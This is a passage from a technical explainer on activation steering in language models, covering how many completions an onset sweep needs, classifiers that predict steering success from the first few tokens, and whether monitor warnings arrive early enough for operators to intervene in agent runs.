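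Later onsets also exclude outputs that have already ended, such as the shortest direct answers in the experiment by He and colleagues. Researchers can either compare only the outputs that last until the final onset, or keep the finished ones and score them as they stand. The first method measures the effect of steering on long outputs, and the second measures its effect across all outputs.

### How many completions does a sweep need?

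The sampling bound that Cheng and colleagues use for dialogues also applies to completions from a saved state, so with ten readout bins and p = δ = 0.05, one onset again needs 104. Using 104 at each of 20 onsets would not be enough, because a 5% risk of error at each one adds up to a bound of 100%. To keep the total risk at 5% over J onsets, we divide δ by J:

m ≥ log(δ / (N·J)) / log(1 − p)

| Onsets | Completions per onset | Total |
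|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 104 |
| 5 | 135 | 675 |
| 20 | 162 | 3,240 |
| 100 | 194 | 19,400 |

With 20 onsets spaced five tokens apart in a 100-token review, the 3,240 completions total about 170,000 tokens. The unsteered curve and the random control each require about 170,000 more.

An empty bin may still be reachable, as in the dialogues. If none of 162 completions is negative, we can be 95% confident that this steering method succeeds less than 1.9% of the time from that state, but a different vector might still work. Cheng and colleagues point out that the guarantees don't carry over to other inputs, readouts or starting states.

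Estimating a success rate takes more data than finding out which bins occur. If the true rate is 75%, 162 completions give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 800 completions.

The precision of the average success rate also depends on how the completions are divided among reviews. Suppose steering succeeds 95% of the time in half of all reviews and 5% of the time in the rest. With 200 completions, taking one from each of 200 reviews gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Taking 20 from each of ten reviews gives a standard error of 14 points, because the result depends heavily on which ten we pick. But finding when the window closes in an individual review requires repeated completions from that review. Running the full sweep on 57 reviews, the number of starting states in the earlier example, would take 184,680 steered completions.

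### Can the first few tokens predict success?

Fan and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to tell whether steering will work. They let the steered model write six tokens, then ran the same tokens through it without steering. Since the text is identical, any difference in the activations comes from the steering. They measured, among other things, how large this difference is, how closely it follows the steering direction and how it changes from token to token. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these measurements to predict whether the complete answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

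The classifier's score is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three labels. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that label that are right with the share of actual cases found. For directions from a difference in means, macro-F1 was about 0.8 on new prompts with familiar concepts and about 0.7 on 30 concepts the classifier had not seen. The classifier recognised 87–93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20–37% of successful ones for under-steered. The first two tokens contributed more than three-quarters of the information it used.

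Some of this accuracy comes from the steering settings alone. On Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier given only the strength and length of the vector scored 0.78 on familiar concepts, compared with 0.80 for the full version. On new concepts, the scores were 0.64 and 0.72, so the activations helped more there.

This is consistent with the cylindrical hypothesis, in which Gao and colleagues argue that individual outcomes can't be predicted from the difference between two activations. The classifier, however, can use the model's response to the first pushes.

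Fan and colleagues also used the classifier to search for a suitable strength. They generated a few tokens at every strength and ranked the strengths by predicted success. Then they generated full answers in that order, stopping at the first success or after 20 attempts. This search found a working strength about 98% as often as generating a full answer at every strength, with about 11% of the tokens. Labels from the same language model determined both when the search stopped and whether it had succeeded, so labeling mistakes could make the search look better than it was, although the labels agreed well with human ones.

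A similar classifier could reduce the computation needed for an onset sweep. With six tokens per completion, the sweep would take about 19,000 tokens instead of 170,000, plus the unsteered passes. But Fan and colleagues trained their classifier only on steering from the start, so it would need new training data from later onsets. Full completions would still be necessary near the edge of the window, where a wrong prediction matters most.

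### When does a warning come in time?

An operator may want to steer only when a monitor detects a problem. The warning is useful only if

detection step + delay < closing step

The delay includes all the tokens the model generates while the monitor runs and the operator responds. Suppose steering can make a review's verdict negative only until token 80, and the model generates ten tokens while the operator responds. A warning at token 60 comes in time, but a more accurate warning at token 75 comes too late.

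A warning can also come too early. *FLUID* (2026), a paper on guiding people through tasks, marks three points for each piece of advice: the first sign that it may be needed, the point when the need is clear, and a "Latest Useful Time". Advice scores highest when given at the second point. For a model, an earlier warning leaves more time to steer but may be wrong more often.

Studies of agents show that the detection step depends on the signal. In *BAGEN* (2026), models judged whether they could still finish a task within a budget. In runs that eventually failed, they still answered yes more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) describes warnings based on visible signs such as loops. In failed runs with a warning, 47–64% of the tokens came after it, depending on the difficulty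 of the task. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that activations predicted failure before the agent's behaviour predicted it equally well.

Having half the tokens left doesn't guarantee that the window is open, and intervening can also do harm. If a share s of runs would succeed anyway, and an intervention rescues a share r of the failing runs but spoils a share d of the others, applying it to every run changes the success rate by

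(1 − s)·r − s·d

With r = 30% and d = 5%, this is a gain of 19.5 points when s is 30% and a loss of 1.5 points when s is 90%. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found the same pattern, with losses where agents usually succeeded and gains of only about 1–3 points where they often failed. It recommends estimating both rates in a small pilot first. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), retrying after a run had finished worked better than intervening during it.

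Timing is especially important when an agent may settle on one interpretation early and ignore later evidence against it. To study this, Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for information. At each step, they measured how similar the activations were across runs of the same question. The more similar the activations were at step 4, the less the runs tended to vary in number of steps (r = −0.35). With only three partial runs per question, a monitor could tell stable questions from variable ones with an AUC of 0.81.

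The monitor detects stability, but not whether the agent is right or has settled too soon. Similarity was about the same on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it usually got right. Much of the signal came from runs that had found the same documents, and the signal disappeared on the hard questions.

A warning at step 4 also leaves little time to act. At that step, 94 of the 100 questions had at least two runs with usable activations, but only 65 did at step 5, probably because many runs had ended. If responding takes one step, the warning may come too late for about a third of the questions.

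Mehta and Datta tested a prompt at step 3, before this signal is available, that told the agent to commit to a strategy. The prompt reduced variation by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length. Compared with the ordinary agent, it reduced variation by 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve.

They also tried activation steering at step 4 on five questions. It reduced variation on two of them, had no effect or slightly increased it on the other three, and sometimes disrupted the reasoning. They suggest that the steering may have come too late, but unlike the prompt, it also acted at only one layer. Trying both interventions at each step from 1 to 5 would help separate these explanations.

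Both interventions were meant to make the agent more settled, so neither shows whether a premature commitment can be undone. To test that, one could give the agent contrary evidence at different steps and record the last step at which the evidence still changes its answer.
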